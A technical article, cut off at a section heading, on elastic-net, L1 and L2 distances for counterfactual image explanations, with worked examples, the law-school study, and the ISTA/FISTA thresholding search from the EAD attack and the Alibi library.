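# Elastic-net distance for counterfactual image edits, and the limits of L1 and L2 pixel norms

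## What the elastic-net distance measures

A counterfactual explanation explains a single decision by a classifier by describing an input that would have received a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations as a way to inform people about automated decisions without disclosing how the software works. In their example, an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, apply the same idea to images. They start with a scanned handwritten 5 and search for an altered scan that the same classifier labels a 6. Comparing the two scans should then show which strokes the label depended on.

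The unchanged input is the *original*, written x0, and the changed version is the *counterfactual*. Subtracting the original from the counterfactual, value by value, gives the *edit*, written δ, so the counterfactual equals x0 + δ. For the loan, the edit is an extra £15,000 in one column of a form. For a scan of 28 by 28 pixels, it is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, and ideally most of them are zero.

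A counterfactual is *valid* if the classifier gives it the desired class. Any 6 from the archive would be valid but would explain nothing about this particular 5, so a counterfactual must also be *minimal*, meaning that the edit is no larger than the change of class requires. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) combines the two requirements in one optimisation problem, which is to find the input x′ with the smallest d(x0, x′) among all inputs that receive the desired class, where d is some measure of distance.

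This draws on the work of the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed "if it had been otherwise" statements in terms of the closest possible world, the one that departs least from ours while making the "if" true. Wachter and colleagues adopted the idea but left open how to measure closeness between worlds, which philosophers have long debated without agreeing. They also did not think the closest world always makes the best explanation, since some variables are beyond a person's power to change, and several different counterfactuals may help more than the single nearest one.

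Practical algorithms also do not solve the minimisation problem exactly. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) calls exact solutions strong counterfactuals, and points that merely have a different label weak ones. Only a strong counterfactual guarantees that every input closer to the original keeps the original class, and so provides information about a whole region.

The choice of counterfactual then depends on d. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that the existing methods that compare candidates by distance all follow one template and differ in the distance they use. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists about a dozen distances and sorts their aims into proximity, meaning how far the values move, and sparsity, meaning how many of them move. It places the elastic net between the two. The plain norms are still in regular use for images.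 For example, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) counts a counterfactual as successful if the class changes while the distance from the original stays under a threshold, and L1 and L2 are two of the four distances it reports.

### Scores, gradients and realistic images

An image classifier computes a *score* for each possible class and answers with the class that scores highest. The raw scores, known as logits, can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores change gradually but the answer changes all at once, so a scanned digit can be much of the way from a 5 to a 6 before its label changes.

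The *gradient* of a score lists how fast the score rises or falls as each pixel becomes slightly brighter. Neural networks are differentiable, so software can compute these rates for all 784 pixels together, and a search can use them to change the image towards the desired class.

An *adversarial example* is an input changed so slightly that people see the same thing, but the classifier assigns it a different label. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) shows three barely altered versions of an ostrich photograph, which a well-known network labels as a safe, a shoe shop and a vacuum. These images meet both requirements for a counterfactual, validity and a small edit, but they explain very little.

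Almost every possible array of 784 numbers looks like static. The arrays that look like handwriting occupy a small part of the space, called the *data manifold*. Wachter and colleagues suspected that adversarial edits move an image slightly outside it. The norms defined next depend only on the edit, not on where the manifold lies.

### The norms and their sum

Write δ₁, δ₂, … δₚ for the changes to the p values of the input. Three ways of condensing them into one number are standard:

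- The L0 norm is the number of changes that are not zero.
- The L1 norm, ‖δ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute changes: |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₚ|.
- The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance.

L0 comes closest to what people mean by a sparse edit, but it is hard to minimise. Each value adds 0 if it is unchanged and 1 if it changes by any amount, so the gradient is zero wherever it exists and can't guide a search. L1 is commonly used instead, as Chen and colleagues note, because it is convex and still tends to produce edits with many exact zeros.

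The elastic-net distance adds a multiple of the L1 norm to the square of the L2 norm:

EN(δ) = β·‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

The number β is the L1 weight. The squared term has a fixed weight of one. Van Looveren and Klaise abbreviate the formula to β·L1 + L2, where "L2" stands for the squared norm, and a reader who takes the square root by mistake will get a different distance. In a search for counterfactuals the elastic net is one half of the quantity to minimise:

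c·f(x0 + δ) + β·‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

The prediction term f falls as the classifier's scores move towards the desired class, and the prediction weight c sets how much f counts relative to the size of the edit.

The elastic-net distance is zero only between identical points and is the same in both directions, but it is not a metric in the mathematical sense because its squared term violates the triangle inequality. That inequality requires that a detour through a third point never be shorter than the direct route. For a single pixel with β = 0.1, the distance from 0 to 1 is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. The distances from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 are each 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3, so the route through 0.5 totals only 0.6.

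This failure is mostly harmless when ranking edits of one fixed original, because squaring the L2 norm does not change the order it gives. Adding the L1 term, however, can make the ranking depend on the strength of the edits. Doubling an edit doubles its L1 norm but quadruples its squared L2 norm, so the L2 term makes up a larger share of the distance as the edit grows. Two edits can therefore swap ranks when both are scaled by the same factor, which cannot happen with a true norm. An example follows.

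### From regression coefficients to pixels

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, originally devised this sum as a penalty on the coefficients of a linear regression, which are the weights it gives to variables when predicting a response. They were motivated by gene data with thousands of genes as predictors and often fewer than 100 samples. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared L2 norm of the coefficients, shrinks all of them but drops none. The lasso, which penalises the L1 norm, sets many coefficients to exactly zero. But it can select no more predictors than there are samples, and it tends to keep only one gene from a strongly correlated group, without regard to which. A regression with both penalties still drops predictors but tends to select correlated ones together, which Zou and Hastie call the grouping effect.

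Chen and colleagues replaced the regression coefficients with the edit to construct adversarial images, and Van Looveren and Klaise used the same expression for counterfactuals. A zero now means an unchanged pixel instead of a discarded gene. Here β is a weight, but in the regression paper it denotes the coefficients, and the weights are λ₁ and λ₂. Dividing the whole search objective by c gives λ₁ = β/c and λ₂ = 1/c, so raising c weakens both penalties, while β alone sets their ratio.

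The elastic net's grouping effect carries over from regression to image edits in a narrower form. Suppose a classifier responds only to the sum of two pixels, and changing the class requires that sum to rise by 0.4. Raising one pixel by 0.4 and raising both by 0.2 give the same L1 norm, 0.4. The squared L2 norm is 0.16 for the single pixel and 0.08 for the pair, so the elastic-net distance is smaller for the even split. The grouping here comes from the classifier's response, whereas in regression it comes from correlations in the data. Two neighbouring pixels that share the same brightness in nearly every real scan are therefore grouped only if the classifier responds to both in the same way.

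Other guarantees from regression do not hold for image edits. The squared error of a linear regression is convex, so adding the elastic net gives a single best solution. A neural network's scores are not convex functions of the pixels, so a search may stop at an edit that is the smallest only among nearby edits. Zou and Hastie also found that the two penalties shrink the regression coefficients twice, and they corrected for this by multiplying the coefficients by 1 + λ₂. The image papers use the sum of the penalties without this correction, which seems right for their purpose. The extra shrinkage harms predictions in regression, but enlarging a finished edit would only move it further past the point where the class changes.

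The regression paper also gives a probabilistic interpretation of the penalty. A squared L2 penalty corresponds to a prior belief that the coefficients follow a bell curve, an L1 penalty to a sharper, heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, and the elastic net to a compromise between the two. For image edits, a small elastic-net distance means the change would be likely if every pixel varied independently. Wachter and colleagues use a similar argument to defend L1 on tabular data, reasoning that someone checking a file for mistakes can reasonably treat errors in separate entries as independent. That assumption fits pixels in a photograph much less well.

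### Two edits of a hundred-pixel image

The choice of norm can change which of two edits counts as smaller. For example, two edits might both produce the desired class in an image of 100 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Edit A brightens one pixel by 0.8, and edit B brightens all 100 pixels by 0.05.

| Measure | Edit A | Edit B | Smaller edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 100 | A |
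| L1 | 0.8 | 5 | A |
| Squared L2 | 0.64 | 0.25 | B |
| Elastic net, β = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.75 | A |
| Elastic net, β = 0.01 | 0.648 | 0.30 | B |

L1 and squared L2 rank the two edits in opposite order, so for the same images and classifier, β determines which edit has the smaller elastic-net distance. The distances are equal when 0.8β + 0.64 = 5β + 0.25, at β ≈ 0.093. The bright dot is the minimal edit when β is above that value, and the faint haze is the minimal edit when β is below it.

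At β = 0.1, the order of the two edits also depends on their strength, as described above. If both edits are 25% stronger, A changes its pixel by 1 and B changes every pixel by 0.0625. A's distance is then 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and B's is 0.625 + 0.391, or about 1.02, so B becomes the smaller edit.

A change of size |δᵢ| to one pixel adds β|δᵢ| to the L1 term and δᵢ² to the squared term. The L1 contribution is larger exactly when |δᵢ| < β. With β at 0.1, each of B's changes is below the threshold and adds 0.005 to the L1 term and 0.0025 to the squared term. A's single change is far above the threshold and adds 0.08 to the L1 term and 0.64 to the squared term. The elastic net therefore behaves like L1 for changes smaller than β and like squared L2 for larger ones.

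Pushing a pixel slightly further from its original value increases the distance at a rate of β + 2|δᵢ|. For an untouched pixel this rate is β. Under squared L2 alone it would be zero, so squared L2 spreads an edit thinly over every pixel that helps even a little. Suppose the prediction term changes at a steady rate gᵢ as pixel i changes. Then moving the pixel lowers the objective only if c|gᵢ| exceeds β, and the best size for the change is (c|gᵢ| − β)/2. At β = 0.1, a pixel with c|gᵢ| = 0.3 should move by 0.1, and a pixel with c|gᵢ| = 0.08 should stay unchanged. Zou and Hastie derive a formula of the same shape for coefficients of uncorrelated predictors, and the search algorithms for images build on the same subtraction.

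Chen and colleagues measured the trade-off between the norms by attacking a classifier of handwritten digits at several values of β, aiming each image at a randomly chosen wrong class. Without an L1 term (β = 0), the successful edits had an average L1 norm of 22.63 and an average L2 norm of 1.953. These averages were 17.4 and 2.001 at β = 0.001, and 13.56 and 2.395 at β = 0.01. The largest change to any single pixel rose from 0.512 of the full range at β = 0 to 0.852 at β = 0.01. Every attack succeeded at all three settings, so raising β led to fewer but stronger pixel changes without reducing the success rate.

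Published values of β differ enough to reverse the comparison between A and B. Chen and colleagues used β = 0.001 for most of their experiments, while Van Looveren and Klaise used 0.1. These values are directly comparable because both papers scale pixels to a range of width one (0 to 1 and −0.5 to 0.5), and the shift cancels when one image is subtracted from the other. In an ordinary image file with 256 grey levels, the border between the two regimes is at about 25 levels for β = 0.1 and a quarter of a level for β = 0.001, which is less than the smallest change the file can store.

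### Units and resolution

Image files usually store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Computing the elastic net on those values multiplies every L1 norm by 255 and every squared L2 norm by 255², or 65,025. If β stays at 0.1, edit A's distance becomes 20.4 + 41,616, about 41,636, and edit B's becomes 127.5 + 16,256, about 16,384. B is now much the smaller edit, although neither picture has changed, because the L1 term is tiny compared with the squared L2 term.

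If every pixel value grows by a factor s, β must also grow by s to preserve the ranking of edits, because both terms of the distance then grow by s². With β = 25.5, the distances are 46,818 for A and 48,769 for B, which are 0.72 and 0.75 times 65,025. The weight c on the prediction term must also grow by a factor of 65,025 to keep the old balance, since the classifier's scores have not changed.

A routine step in image pipelines causes the same problem. It subtracts the average brightness from each pixel and divides by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the division stretches the pixel scale by a factor of 4, and a β of 0.1 on the new scale is equivalent to 0.025 on the old one. That is below the tie at 0.093, so B would win again. A value of β therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the pixel scale.

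Doubling an image's width and height does not change the order of the two edits, so β can stay as it is. Each old pixel becomes a block of four, so for the same visible change, L0, L1 and squared L2 all quadruple, and L2 doubles. At β = 0.1, edit A now covers four pixels and has a distance of 0.32 + 2.56 = 2.88, and edit B covers 400 pixels and has a distance of 2 + 1 = 3.

Enlarging the image so that each pixel becomes four changes the balance between the distance and the prediction term, which c weights. If the classifier gives the enlarged image the same scores, the prediction term is unchanged but the distance is four times as large. Each new pixel has a quarter of the original pixel's influence on the score, so a pixel whose c|gᵢ| was 0.3 becomes four pixels with 0.075 each. All four fall below β = 0.1, so the best edit leaves them unchanged. Multiplying c by 4 restores the old solution.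 Van Looveren and Klaise report from their experiments that when c is too small, the L1 term cancels the changes and no counterfactual appears. Copying a grey image into three identical colour channels has a similar effect, with a factor of 3.

Raw distances from different image collections are therefore hard to compare. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, a standard attack that minimises L2 needed an average L1 norm of 13.62 on CIFAR10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, and 232.2 on the much larger photographs of ImageNet. The average L2 norms were 0.392 and 0.705. The ImageNet changes were thus 17 times as large when measured by L1 but less than twice as large when measured by L2. The classifiers and the subjects of the pictures also differ, so resolution cannot explain the whole gap, but a larger number of pixels would produce a gap of this kind. Dividing L1 and squared L2 by the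 number of values removes the dependence on the number of pixels, provided that c is set for the averaged version.

### Changing the distance on law-school data

Pixels share a unit, but the columns of a table usually do not. Wachter and colleagues used one such table to show how the choice of distance affects an explanation. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict the first-year grades of American law students from their earlier grade-point average, their score on the entrance exam (the LSAT), and their race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. A predicted score of 0 meant an average student. For each of five students, they used three distances to find what would have to differ for the network to predict exactly 0.

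The simplest distance was the squared L2 norm on the raw columns. The second scaled each column by its standard deviation. The last was the L1 norm with each column divided by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the absolute differences between each person's value and the column's median. After this division, a change adds less to the distance in a column where people differ widely, and a few extreme cases hardly affect the MAD. The table gives the counterfactuals for two of the students, from the runs in which race could only be 0 or 1.

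| Distance | Predicted score 0.54: grades 3.7, exam 48.0, race 0 | Predicted score −0.83: grades 2.4, exam 28.5, race 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2, unscaled | grades −1.6, exam 45.9, race 0 | grades 4.8, exam 29.4, race 0 |
| Squared L2, scaled by standard deviation | grades 3.5, exam 33.1, race 0 | grades 2.6, exam 35.7, race 0 |
| L1 divided by MAD | grades 3.7, exam 32.4, race 0 | grades 2.4, exam 35.8, race 0 |

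The unscaled distance led to a negative grade average, which no student can have. It counts a change of one grade point the same as a change of one exam point, though grades span a few points and exam scores span dozens. Moving the first student to grades of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9 gives a squared distance of 5.3² + 2.1², or about 32.5. The plausible answer in the bottom row, an exam score of 32.4 with grades unchanged, gives 15.6², or about 243, so the impossible student is nearer by this measure. When race could take any value, the network's nearest counterfactual for the same student was nearer still and made even less sense, with grades of 3.5, an exam score of 47.9 and a race of 0.9.

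Scaling removed the absurd results. Changing to L1 then left all five students' grades untouched, so the first student's explanation needs only one sentence, about the exam score. Wachter and colleagues plausibly credit L1's tendency to produce sparse solutions, but the scaling changed in the same step, so the two effects can't be separated from the table. The first student's exam score barely differs between the scaled versions, at 33.1 and 32.4. On this evidence, from five students and one small network, the units caused more problems than the choice between L1 and L2.

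In these runs, the counterfactuals for both black students changed race to white under all three distances. Wachter and colleagues take this as evidence that the network's predictions depend on race. They add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depended on. The choice of distance partly determines which facts it describes.

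Their formulas have two problems. The printed expression for the scaled L2 distance divides each squared difference by the standard deviation, but the result would be independent of units only if it divided by the square of the standard deviation. Measuring grades in tenths of a point would multiply their contribution by ten. Dividing by the MAD does remove the dependence on units, as Russell observes, but it fails on variables with two values. The median of such a variable is the more common value, so at least half of all people have a deviation of zero and the MAD is zero. The formula as written therefore divides by zero in the race column, where Russell substituted a rescaled standard deviation. L1 divided by the MAD is still used for tables. For example, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) includes it in a check of how much its results depend on the distance function.

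In scans of handwritten digits on an empty background, most pixels also have a MAD of zero, because they are blank in more than half of the scans. The standard deviation is zero only for pixels that never vary, such as those in the far corners, but dividing by it would heavily penalize changes near the margin, where ink is rare. Chen and colleagues and Van Looveren and Klaise apply no such weights, so in their elastic net a grey speck in the empty margin adds exactly as much to the distance as an equally strong change in the middle of a stroke.

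## Searching for the smallest edit by gradient steps

A 28 by 28 scan has far too many possible edits to compare one by one, so the search starts at the original and changes it in small steps. Chen and colleagues developed this algorithm to construct adversarial examples. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, then used it to explain classifications. To find out what was absent from a handwritten digit, they let the search only add ink. Van Looveren and Klaise allowed both adding and erasing in their search for counterfactuals.

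The quantity to minimise is the one given earlier, now with a limit on the pixels:

minimise c·f(x0 + δ) + β·‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², with every pixel of x0 + δ between 0 and 1

Without the condition on the pixels, the search could make a pixel darker than black or brighter than white, which no image file can store.

### The prediction loss

For a desired class t, Chen and colleagues define the prediction loss from the classifier's raw scores:

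f(x) = max{ (highest score of any other class) − (score of t), −κ }

Suppose a classifier gives a scanned digit a score of 8 for class 5, 3 for class 6 and less than 3 for every other class. If the desired class is 6, the loss is 8 − 3 = 5, and it falls by one for every point the gap narrows. Once class 6 leads by κ, the loss stays at −κ even if the lead grows. The graph of the loss against the gap is a sloped line that meets a flat one, which is why such functions are called hinge losses.

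The flat part of the prediction loss suits a search for small edits. With κ = 0, this loss has no gradient once the class changes, so only the distance term still changes the image, moving it back towards the original. Wachter and colleagues instead penalised the squared difference between the prediction and a chosen value, which moves the prediction towards that value from above or below.

The number κ is a safety margin. At κ = 0, the counterfactual may lie so close to the border between the classes that rounding its pixels to 256 grey levels changes the predicted class. A larger κ prevents this but requires a larger edit. Chen and colleagues used κ = 0 except when they studied the margin itself. The examples in *Counterfactuals Guided by Prototypes*, from the documentation of the open-source library Alibi, which includes Van Looveren and Klaise's method, also use κ = 0.

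If any new class will do, the loss is the original class's score minus the highest other score, again with a floor at −κ. Dhurandhar and colleagues and Van Looveren and Klaise use this form, but Van Looveren and Klaise compute it from probabilities instead of raw scores, which makes the search harder to tune. In the example above, the score for 5 is five points ahead, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.3% if the other eight classes are ignored. A small reduction in this lead shrinks the gap between the probabilities by only 0.013 times as much. At the border between the classes, the factor is 0.5, nearly 40 times as large. A value of c large enough to start the search may therefore be much too large by the time the class is about to change.

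### Finding the prediction weight

If c is too small, the best edit is zero, because c|gᵢ| stays below the L1 weight at every pixel. (Here gᵢ is again the rate at which the prediction loss changes with pixel i.)

A large c can make the search overshoot, because the length of each step is proportional to c. With a step size of 0.01 and c|gᵢ| = 3,000, a pixel would move by 30 in one step and end up fully black or white. Even pixels with little influence would make large jumps. The search may then land far beyond the border, with an edit that takes the distance term many iterations to undo. In theory, the best edit stays the same once c is large enough to make a change of class worthwhile, because with κ = 0 the prediction loss is zero for every valid image.

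Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cfproto*, the implementation in the Alibi library, repeats the whole search from the original image with different values of c. It multiplies c by 10 after each run that finds no valid image. After the first success, each later run uses the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded. If c = 10 fails and c = 100 succeeds, the next run uses 55, and if that succeeds too, the one after uses 32.5.

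With the default settings Seldon lists, the search runs 1,000 iterations for each of ten values of c, so explaining one image takes 10,000 gradient steps. Van Looveren and Klaise name the time needed to find a good range for c as one of two weaknesses of the plain objective, and their prototype term is partly meant to reduce it. The search needs far more computation if only the classifier's outputs are available, because it must then estimate each gradient by moving every pixel slightly up and slightly down. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, that takes 2 × 784 = 1,568 predictions per step.

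### Why gradient descent struggles with the L1 term

Ordinary gradient descent multiplies the gradient of the whole objective by a step size α and subtracts the result from the image. This works well for the squared L2 norm, whose gradient shrinks toward zero as a pixel nears its original value. The gradient of the L1 term stays the same size, changes sign when the pixel crosses its original value, and is undefined at that value.

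With β = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the L1 term moves a pixel by 0.001 per step. If the pixel is 0.0004 above its original value, the next step takes it to 0.0006 below, and the step after that returns it to 0.0004 above. The pixel keeps jumping across its original value without landing on it. The finished edit can contain hundreds of nonzero changes too small to see, even though the L1 term was added to produce exact zeros.

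The remedy is to treat the two parts of the objective separately. Princeton University's *orf523 ista and fista* (2013), a set of lecture notes, describes the general method for minimizing the sum of a smooth function and a simple non-smooth one. The smooth part here is g = c·f + ‖δ‖₂², which is smooth except at the corner in the hinge, and the non-smooth part is β·‖δ‖₁. The L1 norm is simple because it is a sum over pixels, so a program can solve its part of the problem for each pixel independently.

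### ISTA and FISTA step by step

The basic method is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA. Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, added momentum to it and named the result FISTA, for fast ISTA. They wanted to sharpen blurred photographs, so their version pulls values towards zero. The version for image edits pulls them towards the original. One iteration runs as follows:

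1. Gradient step: compute the gradient of g and subtract α times that gradient from the image.
2. Soft-thresholding: move each pixel towards its original value by a fixed amount, the threshold. If the pixel differs from the original by no more than the threshold, restore the original value exactly.
3. Clipping: replace values below 0 by 0 and values above 1 by 1.
4. Momentum, in FISTA only: begin the next gradient step from a point slightly further along the direction of the last change. Chen and colleagues add k/(k + 3) times the difference between the new image and the previous one, where k counts the iterations from zero.
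5. Record keeping: if the classifier gives the new image the desired class, compare its distance from the original with the best so far and keep the smaller.

Suppose two pixels are both at their original value of 0.2, the step size is 0.01, the threshold is 0.1, and the gradients are −30 and −5. The gradient step raises the pixels to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. The first pixel now differs from its original value by 0.3, so soft-thresholding moves it back by 0.1, to 0.4. The second differs by only 0.05, which is below the threshold, so it returns to 0.2. Clipping changes neither. If the second pixel's gradient stays at −5, it will return to 0.2 in every later iteration.

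In the next iteration, the squared L2 norm adds 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 to the first pixel's gradient. If the prediction part is still −30, the total is −29.6, and the pixel moves to 0.4 + 0.296 − 0.1 = 0.596. Momentum adds a quarter of the last change, 0.049, so the following gradient step starts at 0.645. Suppose the image has the desired class at that point. With κ = 0, the prediction part of the gradient is then zero, which leaves only the squared term's 2 × 0.445 = 0.89. The pixel falls to 0.645 − 0.009 − 0.1 = 0.536. If that value is too low for the desired class, the prediction loss raises it again, and the search moves back and forth across the class boundary.

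Beck and Teboulle proved bounds on how quickly ISTA and FISTA approach the minimum. If D is the straight-line distance from the starting point to the solution, and L is a bound on how fast the gradient of the smooth part changes, then after k iterations ISTA's objective value exceeds the minimum by at most LD²/(2k), and FISTA's by at most 2LD²/(k + 1)². Ten times as many iterations reduce ISTA's bound tenfold and FISTA's about a hundredfold. In a deblurring test with a known solution, FISTA needed 275 iterations to reach the accuracy that ISTA had after 10,000.

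Chen and colleagues chose FISTA for this faster rate, but the proof does not cover their problem. The proof requires a convex smooth part and a step size of at most 1/L. A neural network's scores are not convex, and the hinge has a corner where the gradient jumps, so no finite L exists. When κ = 0, this corner lies at the border where the search should end. FISTA may still be faster in practice.

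### The threshold and the step size

The size of the threshold follows from the way Beck and Teboulle derive the algorithm. Near the current image they replace the smooth part by a straight-line approximation, plus a penalty of 1/(2α) times the squared distance moved. If v is a pixel's value after the gradient step and x0 its original value, the remaining task is to find the new value z that minimises

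(z − v)²/(2α) + β·|z − x0|

When z lies above x0, setting the derivative to zero gives (z − v)/α + β = 0, so z = v − αβ. The threshold is therefore the step size times β. In their Georgia Tech lecture notes, Davenport, Egerstedt and Romberg (2021) scale the penalty by the step size in the same way.

The formulas of Chen and colleagues use β itself as the threshold. Their proof that the algorithm is correct omits the factor 1/α in the one-pixel problem, so it holds only for a step size of 1, but they used 0.01. Seldon's Alibi code also compares each pixel's change with β alone, although its documentation describes β as the multiplier of the L1 term.

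At a constant step size, thresholding by β is the same as running the textbook algorithm with an L1 weight of β/α. With α = 0.01, this effective weight is a hundred times the stated one, so the worked example above corresponds to an L1 weight of 10 instead of 0.1. With the textbook threshold of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, the two pixels would have moved to 0.499 and 0.249, and both would still differ from the original image.

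The difference is large enough to reverse which of the previous section's edits is smaller, A (the bright dot) or B (the faint haze). Chen and colleagues mostly used β = 0.001, for which the haze has the smaller elastic-net distance (0.255, against 0.641 for the dot). Their search starts with an effective weight of 0.1, for which the dot is smaller. At Alibi's usual β of 0.1, the effective weight is 10, which is larger than any possible change to a pixel, so the L1 term outweighs the squared term everywhere and the search is close to a pure L1 search. The record-keeping step still uses the stated β, so the search steps towards smaller values of one distance but selects edits by another.

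The step size also shrinks during a run. In the Seldon code, it is the initial value times √(1 − k/K) after k of K iterations. After 75% of the run, the step size has halved and the effective weight has doubled to 20. After 99%, the weight is 100. By then the gradient steps are very short, but soft-thresholding still moves every changed pixel 0.1 closer to the original in each iteration, so a change of 0.4 can vanish within four iterations. A search that returned its last image instead of its best one could therefore lose a valid image found in the middle of the run.

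The simplest correction is to multiply the threshold by the current step size, which gives β the weight it has in the objective. A β tuned for the published rule will then probably need to be much larger, by a factor of about a hundred if the initial step size is 0.01. Under the published rule, the sparsity of the edits depends on β, the step size and the step-size schedule, so all three need to be reported.

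### The experiment behind the method

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,000 correctly classified test images, chosen at random from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each search targeted a particular wrong class. It used nine values of c, starting from 0.001, with 1,000 iterations for each value and an initial step size of 0.01.

The comparison method comes from an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner, which minimises the L2 norm. It writes each pixel as (1 + tanh w)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for any number w, so no clipping is needed. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, then adjusts w. The table compares the average norms from this method with those from thresholding, again for a randomly chosen wrong class. Both methods succeeded on every image in these runs.

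| β | Thresholding: L1 | Thresholding: L2 | Change of variables: L1 | Change of variables: L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.63 | 1.953 | 22.46 | 1.972 |
| 0.0001 | 20.98 | 1.951 | 23.11 | 2.013 |
| 0.001 | 17.4 | 2.001 | 22.42 | 1.977 |
| 0.01 | 13.56 | 2.395 | 22.27 | 2.026 |

Thresholding produced the trade-off between L1 and L2 described earlier, but with the change of variables the L1 norm hardly changed. Chen and colleagues got similar results when they replaced Adam with three other standard optimisers. They attribute the difference to such optimisers being inefficient on functions with corners.

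The threshold suggests a further explanation. At β = 0.01, Adam worked with an L1 weight of 0.01, while thresholding started with an effective weight of 1. A weight of 0.01 has little influence on these images: it makes the L1 term about 0.22, compared with a squared L2 norm of about 4.1. Even a perfect optimiser would gain little by reducing the L1 norm. By the stated distance with β = 0.01, Adam's edits were in fact the smaller ones, at about 4.3 against 5.9 for thresholding. (These sums use squared averages and so are approximate.)

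The same results allow a rough comparison at equal weights, because thresholding with β = 0.0001 starts with an effective weight of 0.01. Thresholding then gives an average L1 norm of 20.98, which is 6% below the 22.27 that Adam reached with β = 0.01. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR10, the figures are 10.4 and 11.51, a difference of 10%. When both methods use the same stated β of 0.01, the differences are 39% and 30%. Thresholding still does somewhat better at equal starting weights, although its effective weight also rises during the run, but most of its apparent advantage seems to come from a much heavier L1 penalty than the one in the formula.

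The desired class affected the size of the edit even more than β did. At β = 0.001, the average L1 norm was 9.8 when the search aimed at the easiest wrong class for each image and 25.5 when it aimed at the hardest. A counterfactual that answers "why not a 6?" can therefore require an edit more than twice as large as one that answers "why not something else?"

### Choosing among the valid images

A run may pass through many valid images, and Chen and colleagues compared two rules for selecting one. The elastic-net rule takes the image with the smallest β·‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², and the L1 rule takes the one with the smallest L1 norm. On MNIST at β = 0.001, switching to the L1 rule reduced the average L1 norm from 17.4 to 14.11, but the L2 norm rose from 2.001 to 2.211 and the largest change to a single pixel rose from 0.594 to 0.768 of the full range.

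The gap between the rules is so wide because the elastic-net rule selects almost entirely by L2 at this setting. An L1 norm of 17.4 adds 0.017 to a distance of about 4, less than half a percent. The L1 rule is closer to the search's own objective, which gives the L1 norm an effective weight of at least 0.1. At β = 0.01, the L1 rule still gave the smaller average L1 norm, 11.69 against 13.56.

Neither rule is better in general. If an edit is described as small under a certain distance, the search should select by that distance, with the same β. Seldon's code applies the elastic-net rule across the runs for all values of c, so it may return an image from any run.

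### Signs of a badly tuned search

Algorithms that alternate a gradient step with a step such as soft-thresholding are also known as forward-backward splitting. *A Field Guide to Forward-Backward Splitting* (2014) warns that their performance is highly sensitive to implementation details, and it treats step size, starting point and stopping rule at length. For image edits, several symptoms point to particular faults:

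- The search finds no valid image and the edit stays at zero. The prediction loss is too weak for the threshold. A pixel can leave its original value only if α·c|gᵢ| exceeds the threshold, so printing the largest gradient shows how far c has to rise. If the loss uses probabilities and the classifier is nearly certain, the gradients may be close to zero everywhere, and raw scores will work better.
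- Every value of c succeeds. The search has not yet found out how small c can be. Starting from 10 and halving after each success, ten runs get no lower than about 0.02, so the next attempt should start from a smaller value.
- Large areas jump to pure black or white in the first few iterations. The steps are too long, because either c or α is too large. A few extreme pixels are normal when the L1 weight is high.
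- The new class leads by a wide margin although κ is 0. The search has overshot the border. Shrinking the whole edit by a tenth and classifying the result again is a quick check: if the image is still valid, the edit was not minimal.
- The L1 norm barely responds to β. Either a general-purpose optimiser is handling the L1 term, or β is so small that the term is negligible beside the squared L2 norm. Computing the two terms separately shows which.
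- The L1 norm rises as β rises. On CIFAR10 with the L1 rule, Chen and colleagues found average L1 norms of 5.15 at β = 0.005, 5.28 at 0.01 and 6.57 at 0.05. They blame excessive shrinking and thresholding. A likely mechanism is that a high threshold restores pixels that would have helped, so the remaining ones have to change by more.
- The number of changed pixels depends on the step size or the planned number of iterations. This points to a threshold that does not scale with the step size. In Seldon's code, the planned length of a run also sets how quickly the step size shrinks, so extending the run changes the effective L1 weight at every iteration after the first.
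- The total loss is flat for most of each run, or one term makes up nearly all of it. A flat curve means that fewer iterations would do, as in Alibi's own example with 500 per value of c. If one term dominates, the others have little influence on the edit, and their weights need adjusting. Alibi's documentation recommends plotting the terms separately to check for this, and testing the default weights on one's own data.

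## Testing small edits on handwritten digits

A search can work as intended and still return an edit that explains nothing. This is easiest to check on MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits on which researchers first tried the elastic net as a tool for explanation, because anyone can judge whether a supposed 6 looks like a 6. But each MNIST scan has only 784 grey values and shows a single digit on an empty background, so a method that succeeds there may still fail on photographs. Failures on MNIST are more informative than successes because they occur under easy conditions.

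### The Contrastive Explanations Method

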